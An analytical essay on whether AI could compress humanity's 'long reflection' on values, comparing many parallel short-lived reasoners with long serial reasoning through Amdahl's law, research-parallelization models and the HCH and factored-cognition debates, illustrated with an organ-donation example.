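# Many parallel AI reasoners or one long line of thought in moral deliberation

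## The proposal to compress moral reflection with AI

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions about the long-term future. Philosophers in the effective altruism movement put the idea forward in the late 2010s and typically imagined a period of ten thousand years or more. By 2026, some people in the same circle thought months might be enough, because AI systems would do much of the thinking.

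That hope depends heavily on running many copies of an AI system at once. A company can run a million copies, and in a month at human speed they would do about 83,000 years of thinking in total. It is far from obvious that a million month-long arguments are equivalent to one argument that lasts 83,000 years.

### Why reflect before deciding

The case for waiting starts from how badly thoughtful people have gone wrong about morality. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its introduction cites Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races ranked above others. MacAskill thinks it extremely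 likely that people today are making moral errors just as serious and cannot see them. Nothing alerts people to a moral error the way a collapsing bridge alerts an engineer to a mistake in the physics, and MacAskill thinks only further moral reflection can expose such errors.

Later generations on one planet can sometimes correct earlier mistakes, but this may not be possible once humanity settles other star systems, because the settlers would take their values with them and nobody could easily call them back. MacAskill therefore proposed that humanity first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing and acquire far more intelligence and knowledge than it has now. It would then hold off from settling space or building civilisation in any one direction while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years debating what is of value. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one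 part in a hundred thousand, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. MacAskill likewise compared the delay to the time a person takes to think before choosing a career.

The plan also appeals politically because people who disagree about what the best future looks like can still agree to keep their options open while they find out.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the idea part of a larger strategy in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The forum post *What is existential security* describes Ord's three phases: humanity lowers the risk of catastrophe and keeps it low, then carries out the Long Reflection, then works to achieve its potential. In the passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that people in the second phase could "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire".

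The idea has had critics from early on. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, objected that a world run by careful, modest and altruistic thinkers has already escaped most of the bad outcomes. Gloor saw the danger in events that pass a point of no return before such people get control. MacAskill himself thought in 2018 that such an orderly sequence was very unlikely. A pause of thousands of years would be very hard to achieve politically, which is one reason a shorter one appeals.

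### From 10,000 years to months

Estimates of how long moral reflection would take have changed greatly in under nine years. MacAskill's figure of 10,000 years dates from January 2018. Later that year, he suggested "a million years or something" in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave "perhaps tens of thousands of years", as MichaelA records. In January 2026, MacAskill (2026) wrote in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that the reflective process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". By November, Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, had the impression that thinkers in the field took estimates of weeks or months seriously.

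The early figures reflect how much time humanity could spare. MacAskill could be generous because a delay of 10,000 years is negligible next to billions of years. The recent figures reflect how much thinking AI might supply. None of them was calculated from how much moral thinking there is to do, so the fall in the figures doesn't show that estimates of that amount have improved.

MacAskill already gave AI a role in the Future of Life Institute interview. He wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that people could learn from. People would keep the judgments about right and wrong, or hand them over gradually, maybe over a very long period. He said that simply telling the machines to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". Under his arrangement, the human judges set the pace, however fast the arguments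 arrive. The share of the work that people expect AI to do has changed since then, as Torges also observes.

*Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, from Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill now works, suggests that reflection might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on doing all of it themselves rather than deferring to AI advisers. Otherwise it might take "just months". It also imagines the country leading in AI convening delegates from the whole world for one month to write a constitution for the period after human-level AI. The delegates could adopt a temporary text that lasts a year, then extend the process again if they need to. A one-month convention is radical, but governments could conceivably agree to it. It is harder to imagine them agreeing to a pause lasting centuries.

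MacAskill uses "viatopia" for any society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. More exactly, he defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The long reflection is one design for such a society. He deliberately leaves length out of the definition because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, might supply so much thought that the wait would be short.

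### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the general argument for compression in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They use "technological" broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their list of the last century's advances includes penicillin, second-wave feminism, animal rights and population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be.

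The reasoning compares growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the systems were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI researchers the world can run grows 25-fold a year. If AI effort and human effort are equal at some date and the trends hold, AI does 25 times as much research as humans one year later and more than 600 times as much after two years.

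MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most where researchers can advance by pure reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where they must wait for slow or expensive experiments. Their examples don't include ethics, but it looks like a good candidate for large gains. Moral philosophers seldom have to wait for experimental results because their field lacks outside feedback, which also makes moral errors easy to miss.

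Humans, however, do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of everything else to living through the last century while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that human reasoning, decision-making and institutions fail to keep up. Reflection that requires human thought therefore gains much less from AI than reflection that does not.

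Torges thinks that even if AI compresses intellectual progress, it does not follow that AI compresses moral reflection, because learning what is true differs from coming to value something new. The inference also has an earlier gap, because the growth figures count researchers and do not measure how long a piece of thinking has to take.

### More reasoners, faster reasoners, better steps

Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. What it has learned is stored in a large file of numbers, and an operator can copy the model by loading that file onto another machine. The copies start out identical, but each works on the text it receives and has no access to the others' work unless someone passes it along.

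Current AI models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a model has to write them in order. However, an operator can start ten thousand separate chains at the same time.

There are three ways to fit more thinking into a given amount of wall-clock time (time as the outside world measures it): run more reasoners at once, run each step of reasoning faster, or improve the thinking in each step so that fewer steps are needed. As an example of the third, a mathematician who knows the right theorem can do in one line what takes a student twenty pages.

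Parallel breadth is the number of reasoners or lines of thought running at the same time. Serial depth is the number of reasoning steps that must be done in order because each needs the previous step's result.

One examiner needs about 167 hours to mark a thousand exam papers at ten minutes each. A thousand examiners need ten minutes, plus some time to agree on a marking scheme beforehand and compare standards afterwards. The job has great breadth and very little depth. A difficult proof has more depth when the mathematician does not know what the twelfth step should be until she has seen how the eleventh came out. A thousand colleagues can try other routes and check her finished work. They make it more likely that somebody finds a proof, but she still has to finish step eleven before she can write step twelve.

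The moral deliberation that MacAskill first described would have ten billion people debate for 10,000 years, for a total of 10^14 person-years of thought. AI could match that total in a month with either 1.2 quadrillion reasoners at human speed or ten billion at 120,000 times human speed. The choice between them can matter a great deal, because each human-speed reasoner would think for only a month. Each fast reasoner would think for the equivalent of 10,000 years, and in year 3,000 it could build on what the others concluded in year 2,999.

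The forecasts tend to assume more AI reasoners working in parallel. The baseline estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that all the new computing power goes to running more AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say developers could instead use some of it for fewer but smarter models, or for longer serial reasoning by each model, and they expect a mixture. However, a model that writes twice as many reasoning steps at the same speed takes twice as long.

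### What it would mean to get an answer right

Whether moral thought loses anything when it is spread over many reasoners depends on its purpose. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this, and hold that moral judgments express or depend on people's attitudes, or ultimately rest on choices.

For a realist, deliberation succeeds when it arrives at the moral fact, and any group of reasoners can be judged by how reliably it does so. An anti-realist needs another standard, such as what a person would endorse after reflecting well. Different good ways of reflecting may then lead the same person to different conclusions, with no independent fact that makes one of them correct. MacAskill, who leans towards realism, said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he hoped very well-informed people with a vast amount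 of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and that their failure to converge would make him doubt that there is.

On either view, it is hard to tell when moral deliberation has gone well, whereas a mathematician can have a proof checked. In a reply to MacAskill's essay, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and suggested that settling the matter would take a breakthrough in understanding philosophical method itself. If Dai is right, a million reasoners could produce billions of arguments and leave people no better able to choose among them. The same worry applies to one reasoner who thinks for a million years.

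Moral deliberation is also a mixture of activities. People split a question into parts, reason step by step, take votes, combine their verdicts and trade arguments. They revise one belief to fit another, come to understand something they had only been told, or leave a problem alone for a while. Some of these activities may divide as easily as a stack of exam papers, while others may be hard to divide, like the proof. Which of them can many reasoners share, and what do they lose when they do?

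## How much time extra reasoners can save

Computer designers have long faced this problem. Their rule for how much time extra processors can save is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts his 1967 paper.

Suppose a share p of a job divides evenly among n workers, and a single worker has to do the rest in order. If the whole job takes one worker one unit of time, n workers need 1 − p for the serial part and p/n for the rest. The speed-up S is therefore

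S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be split among workers, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred about 9.2 times as fast and a thousand about 9.9 times. No number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast, because the 10% that can't be split still takes a tenth of the original time.

With many reasoners, even a tiny share of work that must be done in sequence matters. A million AI copies can do a million months of thinking in one month if all of it can be divided among them. If one of those months of thinking has to come before the rest, the project takes two months and the speed-up halves.

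The law also applies when AI speeds up some tasks and leaves others alone. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress and calculates that if AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 65% faster. Duraisamy concedes that this is simplistic, since the bottlenecks may change. The same limit applies to MacAskill's early plan, in which people keep the moral judgments for themselves. If judging made up a tenth of a 10,000-year debate and people did it at their usual pace, the debate would still last at least 1,000 years.

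A single percentage describes a job only crudely, because two serial parts can sometimes run side by side. Computer scientists therefore use two quantities, which the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* calls work and span. Work is the time one processor would need to do the whole job. Span is the time an unlimited number of processors would need, which depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. The speed-up can never exceed work divided by span, and complexity theorists believe that for some problems no method makes the span short.

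### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied similar reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his toy model, the job takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into 180 pieces of five years each. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them in less time.

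Twenty workers who waste no time need 50 years. Forty need 25 years, with four each doing one long piece and the other 36 each doing five short ones. Eighty also need 25 years, and half their time goes unused. Soares expected real researchers to be much less efficient. He imagined 1,800 people spending ten years on the short pieces, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and then only half the time. Hiring more people can make up for this inefficiency, but it doesn't shorten the long pieces.

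A tenth of the work here is serial, so Amdahl's law would suggest a maximum speed-up of ten. The maximum in the model is forty because the four long pieces can run at the same time. If each piece needed the result of the one before, the work would take at least 100 years and the maximum speed-up would be ten. To work out how long moral inquiry must take, one would therefore need to know which parts depend on the results of others, as well as how much of it is serial.

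Soares made up the numbers, but he had reasons for expecting long pieces. He thought that a large army of people could study the behaviour of AI systems in parallel, but that finding the right concepts was slow work for a few people. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought required somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic ideas. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts. A new generation has to learn those concepts well enough to see what is wrong with them, and still be young enough to invent others. Soares doubted that any number of people could solve alignment in five years if it needed three of these generational turnovers.

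The examples are suggestive, but they only show how the work was done, and nobody knows whether a thousand well-coordinated colleagues could have reached general relativity sooner.

### Whether researchers stack

Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack": four times as many of them would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Each newcomer able to lead research tended to pursue a new direction. Partners and support staff might double a leader's speed, but another leader did not increase it. In the most pessimistic version, every leader's approach would take 30 years to work, so the answer would arrive 30 years after the first leader began, however many others joined.

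Several readers replied that trying many approaches at once is a good strategy when nobody knows which will work quickly. One simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are far better than the typical one, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of draws. The same reader agreed that Soares's point still holds if every approach needs some minimum time.

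A small calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose each approach takes five years plus a random period that averages 25 years. The random period has an exponential distribution, so once it begins, an unfinished approach always has the same chance of finishing in the next year. One approach takes 30 years on average. With 25 independent approaches, the first success comes after six years on average, and with a thousand it comes after five years and nine days. The first 24 extra approaches save 24 years, and the next 975 save less than one. Copies of the same AI model would probably save less, since they tend to think of the same approaches.

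Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that safety research is harder to do in parallel than other AI research. His doubt matters to Soares's wider argument against speeding up AI to get more safety work done. It matters less here, because work in two fields can be equally easy to split among researchers and still have a minimum time that adding researchers can't reduce.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

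Economists who forecast the effects of automated research usually assume that some effort is wasted when many people work at once. In the formula that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is ¾, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times the progress, and a million times as many produce about 32,000 times. Each added researcher helps less than the last, but the formula puts no limit on how fast research can go.

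In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. A robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Duplication is also a problem. A company that doubles everything in its factory can at least make twice as many robots, but when two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

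Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is limited by either raw research effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. Examples of this technology include software that organises a team of AI agents and an accurate simulator of a production line, which would let the engineers test many changes at once. At any given moment, the available technology limits how much research effort can be used effectively, though better technology raises that limit.

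The effect of automating research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecast of explosive progress stands. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

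Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about speed. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to runaway growth (a singularity) within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Trammell's ceiling would remain even after AI took over every research task, so reconciling the two results requires finding out how high that ceiling is.

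Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. One candidate is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The experimenters could see when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay this. They would have to separate the effect of crowding from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. The technical paper behind Trammell's report adds a historical test, which is to identify which past improvements people could have found at the same time and which made sense only after an earlier one.

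*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories running in parallel, each producing 40 papers, with one laboratory working alone. The three reached accuracy milestones sooner, but they cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant. Three laboratories are far too few to show the limit of this speedup. Better results from a larger group would also not show how much the agents gained from one another. *GitSwarm* (2026), a study of AI agents that share a repository of experiments, makes this point about its own findings. Measuring that gain requires tracing which earlier discoveries each agent used.

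### How much one AI reasoner can think in a month

Soares's 25-year pieces of work would take people that long. A faster thinker could finish one sooner without splitting it up, so it is worth estimating how much serial thought a single AI reasoner can do.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an output speed of 103 tokens a second for what was then the top-ranked model. At that speed, the model would write 267 million tokens in 30 days without a break, or about 200 million English words by the rule of thumb that four tokens make three words. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second.

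A person who thought at the pace of speech, about 150 words a minute, for eight hours every day would get through about 26 million words a year.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 103 | up to 750 |
| Words in 30 days | 200 million | 1.5 billion |
| Human thinking time for as many words | 7.6 years | 55 years |
| Time to match 25 human years | 98 days | 14 days |
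| Time to match 10,000 human years | 108 years | 15 years |

On these figures, one AI reasoner could fit a long human career into a month, and Soares's long pieces would no longer be much of an obstacle. A single line of thought as long as MacAskill's 10,000-year debate would still take at least 15 years, but the debate may not need a line that long, since much of it might be people working in parallel.

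The comparison assumes that words are a fair measure of thought. Some evidence supports using the pace of speech. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also tended to count quickly in their heads. Scientific American reports an estimate that human cognition handles about 10 bits a second, and ordinary speech carries roughly that much if each letter carries about one bit. But people can abbreviate their inner speech or think without words, so the table may understate how much thinking a person does in a year.

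It also assumes that a word of AI reasoning achieves as much as a word of human thought. MIT's *The cost of thinking* reports that reasoning models do the most processing on the same kinds of problems that take people longest. That makes token counts a reasonable guide to which problems are harder, but it doesn't show how many tokens are equivalent to a second of human thought.

Whether an AI model thinks faster than a person can depend on whether speed is measured in words or computation. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, estimated that the human brain does enough computation to run the language models of that time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. By that standard, a model writing 103 tokens a second thinks more slowly than a person. One reply was that speed should be judged on tasks both can complete, where models were already ten to a hundred times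 faster. That test is better for moral deliberation, but it is hard to apply when nobody can say what counts as completing the task.

The month of AI thought in the table is also less continuous than it appears. Claude Fable 5.2 can take in about a million tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis equates with 1,500 A4 pages. At 103 tokens a second, it would write that much in under three hours and then have to drop or summarise earlier text. This would happen more than 250 times in the month.

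Extra speed also costs more than extra reasoners. In May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard one for 2.5 times the speed, and that the speed advantage had since fallen to about 1.75 times. A buyer could run six standard copies for the same price, which is a good reason to use many copies when the work can be divided.

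### How far the models fit moral inquiry

Some moral reasoning depends on the results of other moral reasoning, so the limits set by work and span apply to it. Coordination is also a problem. If a million reasoners each submit one page, Claude Fable 5.2 would have to fill its context window more than 600 times just to read them. Duplication is less clearly a waste in ethics, because a second judge who independently reaches the same verdict gives people some reason to trust it, even though a second copy of an argument adds nothing.

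Trammell names waiting for experiments to finish as one bottleneck. This is mostly not a problem in ethics, unless people have to live under a new arrangement before they can judge it.

Soares's claim about concepts is harder to apply to moral deliberation. Population ethics seems to fit it. In 1984 Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Later philosophers tried to build theories that avoid it, and some proved that no theory can do so while meeting several other plausible conditions. They needed Parfit's problem, or something like it, to start. Yet Henry Sidgwick had compared total and average happiness a century earlier, and the gap may have had more to do with philosophers' interests than with the amount of thinking done in between. Some of the delay Soares describes also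 arises because people take decades to train and often become attached to the ideas they trained on. A new AI copy doesn't need those decades, though it may inherit the same bad concepts from its training.

The models of Amdahl and Soares also assume a job of known size with a recognisable end. Nobody has measured how much of moral inquiry must be done in sequence, and the inquiry may have no endpoint. That possibility weakens the case for trying many approaches at once, which depends on noticing when one has succeeded. A thousand moral reasoners may each reach a different defensible position, and nobody has estimated how long it would take to compare them.

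## Splitting a moral question among short-lived reasoners

A thousand people working on the same moral question could each take a different piece of it, instead of each writing an essay on the whole question for somebody to compare. Alignment researchers have studied an extreme version of this, in which nobody works for more than about a day or reads most of what the others write.

### A man who consults copies of himself

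Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the process. When Christiano first posted the idea in 2016, it was the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". Anti-realists about ethics need such a specification because they have to say what counts as reflecting well.

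Each copy, or node in the tree, starts with Hugh's knowledge and one written question. He has a fixed time, perhaps an hour or a day, to think and send written questions to new copies. In the idealised version, his clock stops while he waits, so each answer seems to arrive immediately. He must return a written answer before his time runs out, and his part is then over.

One reader asked how the process could finish. If Hugh passes a hard question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split the rest into smaller questions. If he can't prove a conjecture, he might ask for three lemmas, smaller results that together would prove it. The copy who gets the first lemma might ask for three simpler ones, and so on until a copy can write a proof directly. A copy who gets stuck can report that.

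The questions have to get smaller. Christiano agreed that if they depend on each other in a circle, more than one set of answers fits the definition, and some of those answers could be bad. Moral questions seem prone to this circularity. Whether a practice is wrong may depend on whether it is degrading, which may in turn depend partly on whether it is wrong.

In the same discussion, Christiano was asked what a tree with ten levels of copies could do if each copy had one day and ten questions. He guessed that the copies might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but said this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

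A tree of that size contains 1.1 billion copies, who together do about three million years of thinking. If every copy can send all ten questions at once, they finish in ten days. If every question depends on the answer to the one before, only one copy can work at a time and the job takes the full three million years. On the earlier assumption about inner speech, AI copies as fast as Claude Fable 5.2 would need about 16 minutes to write as many words as a person thinks in a day. They would finish in 2.6 hours if the questions were sent at once, and in 33,000 years if each depended on the last answer. Christiano's definition does not account for this difference because it stops the clock.

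### Follow-up questions and pointers

In the basic tree, a copy receives one question and returns one answer. Strong HCH, a later version, lets Hugh consult the same copy again, and the copy remembers their earlier exchange. Ought, a research organisation that has studied how to split up reasoning, describes this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* as separating the creation of an agent from sending it messages.

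Copies in Strong HCH can also send each other pointers, which are short labels that stand for another copy or for something too long to put in a message. Hugh could pass on a pointer to ten thousand statements from bereaved families, and the next copy could open only the ones he needed. Pointers also extend what the tree can compute in principle.

Longer exchanges bring back some of the waiting that the tree was meant to avoid, since Hugh has to read one reply before he can write a sensible follow-up. If a copy stays in the conversation for months, that copy is no longer a short-lived reasoner.

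### Organ donation as an example

Suppose Hugh has to decide whether a government may take organs for transplant from everyone who dies, including people who refused while alive. He can't answer straight away, so he puts three questions to three copies of himself. Each copy asks two more.

| Hugh's question | What the copy asks, and the answers he gets | What he sends back to Hugh |
|---|---|---|
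| How many lives a year would compulsion save, compared with letting people opt out? | How many more patients would survive because they got a transplant? *About 800.* How many people would die because fear of the law kept them away from hospitals? *Perhaps 100.* | About 700, but the second figure is a guess. |
| Can a government wrong someone by using her body after her death? | Is it wrong to break a promise to a dying person if nobody will find out? *Yes.* Do her wishes about her body deserve similar respect? *Yes, especially if her religion requires her family to bury her whole.* | Yes, though less seriously than if she were alive. |
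| Does anything governments already do to the dead justify this? | What do they do without consent? *Some order post-mortems after suspicious deaths.* Is taking organs similar enough? *Only partly. Doctors do a post-mortem to learn how that person died, but surgeons would use her organs to treat somebody else.* | A serious public need can outweigh a refusal. This doesn't show that the need for organs does. |

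Hugh reads the three messages and answers no. He thinks a government may take organs from people who left no instructions but should respect a refusal.

Ten copies took part, counting Hugh. If each used a full hour, they did ten hours of work. The three branches can run at the same time, but in the third the copy has to learn what governments already do before he can ask whether that is similar. The longest chain takes four hours, so splitting the work makes it two and a half times as fast. The speed-up would be smaller if the second message prompted Hugh to ask whether the family's agreement makes a difference.

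Hugh decided for himself whether 700 lives outweigh the wrong of overriding people's refusals, since none of the messages contained an answer. He could have given that to another copy as a fourth question, but that copy would have had to weigh the same two things or find other considerations to weigh. The second copy also made a judgment when he wrote that the wrong is less serious than it would be to a living person. However finely the question is split, someone always has to decide what the answers together imply.

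### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the idea behind such trees as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The factored cognition hypothesis is the much stronger claim that people can do any task by splitting it repeatedly until a person can do each of the smallest pieces directly.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on the subject, argues that this treats two different hypotheses as one. In his terms, an explanation of a claim s is a list containing claims s₁, s₂, … sₙ and the claim that these imply s, so anyone who disputes s must dispute something on the list. Explaining each claim in the same way produces a tree.

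One hypothesis is that the correct answer to every question has a tree of explanations in which a person can check every claim at the bottom. The other is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question. The second is stronger, because Hugh and his copies don't know the answer when they start and have to think of the right questions themselves.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on asking whether, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it. Most people can follow the argument once someone suggests this question, but few would think of it themselves. In Harth's toy model, only one possible explanation is simple enough to use, and a copy can examine a hundred chosen at random. If there are a million possible explanations, the copy's chance of finding the usable one is one in ten thousand.

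Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, is less worried, because a large enough tree could try a huge number of splits. Christiano proposes training an AI model to imitate a person working with the previous model's help, then repeating this with the new model. Each repetition adds roughly one level to the tree. If each copy asks two questions, about a hundred repetitions would approximate a tree of 10³⁰ copies. Harth rules out this kind of brute force because he doubts that a trained model could imitate it.

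Hugh may well have missed a good question about organ donation, because he never asked how many of the people who refuse would agree if a doctor talked it over with them. If most would, the country could get most of the extra organs without forcing anyone, and his hardest comparison would matter little. In mathematics, a copy who misses a useful lemma usually ends up without a proof and knows it, whereas Hugh still got an answer and had no sign that anything was missing.

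If there are no independent moral facts and the right answer is simply whatever HCH returns, the second hypothesis is also trivially true. It would be more useful to test whether Hugh would reach the same answer by thinking alone for a very long time. Christiano agrees that the tree does no better than Hugh would alone with that much time, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has little time.

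### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some thinkers reach answers by steps they can't describe. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu describes a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and the house for which the numbers to the left add up to the same total as those to the right. (It is house 204 on a street of 288.) The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

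Zhu accepts that people can check Ramanujan's results by explicit reasoning, since mathematicians have verified nearly all of them, but doubts that a tree of written questions and answers could have found them. Shah has also described this as the kind of case that would be hard for factored cognition. Wei Dai thought the copies might manage it by working out how such a mind operates and then reasoning the same way, but warned that the work required could grow very steeply with the complexity of the thinking they had to analyze.

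Harth answers in *Intuition* that steps people can't explain are ordinary. A person catching a ball doesn't know how her brain works out where it will land. People say "intuition" when they can't justify a result afterwards, but nearly all thinking relies on hidden steps. Harth calls these steps primitives, and Ramanujan had some extraordinary ones.

This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help HCH much. Developing new primitives usually takes talent and far more experience than a copy can get in a day. Hugh's copies start with all of his primitives, so choosing an expert as Hugh gives the tree a better initial set, but the copies can't add many more.

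Intuition needn't be a problem if people can test it. A copy can ask how often a source of hunches was right in the past and trust it accordingly. Ramanujan's hunches would pass this test, because others proved his claims by different means. Someone's moral intuitions are much harder to test, because whoever judges her past verdicts will have to rely on moral intuitions too. In that respect the objection is worse for ethics than for mathematics. Hugh's everyday moral sense does survive the splitting, because every copy has it.

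### What a copy can learn in a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later ran, doubts that short-lived copies can master a deep subject together. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines copies who know only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra in their single day. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus. He thinks the copies would be passing messages that none of them understood. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no everyday comparison that would let someone without real calculus use this method in a design.

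Christiano kept the reasoners short-lived because the AI would learn from examples of what a person does with a question, and collecting enough examples would be too expensive if each took a month. He replied to Yudkowsky that they disagreed about how far people can split intellectual work, and proposed to settle the disagreement by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

Today's AI models make the objection less pressing for subjects people already know. A new copy of a language model starts with calculus and a great deal of moral philosophy from its training. Claude Fable 5.2 can also take in about as many words at once as a person thinks in ten days. The difficulty remains for ideas nobody has had yet. Copies that needed months to develop a new moral concept would have to pass it on half-finished, in writing, to other copies that didn't yet have it.

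Yudkowsky also points out that a system of good people doesn't necessarily do good. If no copy understands what the whole tree is working out, none can notice that it is going wrong. Christiano agrees that this can happen, but thinks the trouble comes from particular pressures within a system, and hopes to combine the copies without creating those pressures.

This second worry is especially serious for moral questions, because people would consult a tree of Hughs to get Hugh's moral judgment. In the organ-donation example, he understands everything that reaches him, but in a tree a hundred levels deep, the answer might depend on an argument that no copy saw as a whole and that Hugh would have rejected if he had seen all of it.

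### Reporting and leaving

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience, compares factored cognition to a meeting at which each person presents a report and then goes home. In an ordinary meeting, someone can sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success, and then speak up. If everyone who knows about the failure has already left, nobody mentions it. Byrnes thinks a single mind works much like the ordinary meeting, with many small routines that each wait for a cue.

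Suppose the copy who estimated how many people would avoid hospitals noticed that nearly all of them belonged to one minority that doctors had mistreated in the past. He had been asked for a number, so he sent back "perhaps 100". Hugh then weighed 700 lives without knowing that the deaths on the other side would be among people with good reason to distrust the government. Had he known, he might have thought the law unjust as well as less effective.

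Strong HCH helps only if Hugh thinks to go back and ask his copies. He could send every copy a draft of his decision and invite objections, which is easy with nine other copies and much harder with a billion. Engineers face the same problem when the best fix for a fault in one component is a change to another. But engineers can see that the machine is failing, whereas Hugh has no such signal, and in ethics people often can't tell beforehand which facts will matter.

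### Ordinary thinking also splits questions

Harth's essays offer a partial defence of factored cognition. To multiply 12 by 17 in her head, a person might work out 10 times 17 and 2 times 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present asks what her friend enjoys or has complained about lately. If people normally think this way, the fact that HCH breaks questions up can't be a fatal objection to it.

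However, a person thinking alone can use what she learns from each question to ask a better one. Hugh can do this too, but only for an hour or a day. In Harth's model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is a tenth, 20 questions multiply it by 6.7 and 200 questions by 190 million. The formula is only a rough approximation, but it shows why ten people who ask 20 questions each might understand far less than one person who asks 200.

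Hugh gets more from each question, because he receives a finished answer that may contain years of work. He can also ask a copy what he should ask next. To get useful advice, though, he has to write down everything relevant he has learned, and the copy has to absorb it in the time available. Harth tentatively concluded that finding the next good question may be most of the work in hard thinking and that people can't split that work very well. He therefore expected HCH to fall short of superintelligence unless it used brute force.

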